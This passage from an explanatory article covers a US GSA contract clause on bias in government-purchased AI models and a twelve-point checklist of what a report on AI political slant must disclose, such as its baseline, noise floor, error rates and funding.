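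The final clause took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. Vendors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases a model's bias. The natural baseline for judging an increase is the previous version, so the vendor of a model that has always been slanted would have nothing to report.

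### What a report must state

A reader can judge a verdict on slant only if the report includes the following:

1. **The baseline,** the reason for choosing it, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing any results.
2. **The question,** including whose decision the text informs and the smallest difference that matters.
3. **The system,** with its version, settings, standing instructions and test dates, and the exact wording of the requests.
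4. **The source,** including who compiled it, how the evaluator divided it into facts and sorted them by side, and any known gaps.
5. **The noise floor,** with the number of summaries, requests and dossiers behind it.
6. **Every planned measure,** in its own units and with an interval, including those that disagree with the verdict.
7. **The people,** meaning who read, rated and labelled the texts, what they could see, and how each side answered.
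8. **The error rates** on clean texts and planted slants, separately for each kind and direction.
9. **All the topics tested,** with the correction used, the average lean and the spread.
10. **What each percentage counts.** OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT traffic, for example, was a share of all responses, not of political ones.
11. **Interests and access,** including who paid for the test and whether the vendor could have trained on it.
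12. **The verdict,** in a sentence that gives the direction, the size and the baseline, followed by the result that would have changed it.
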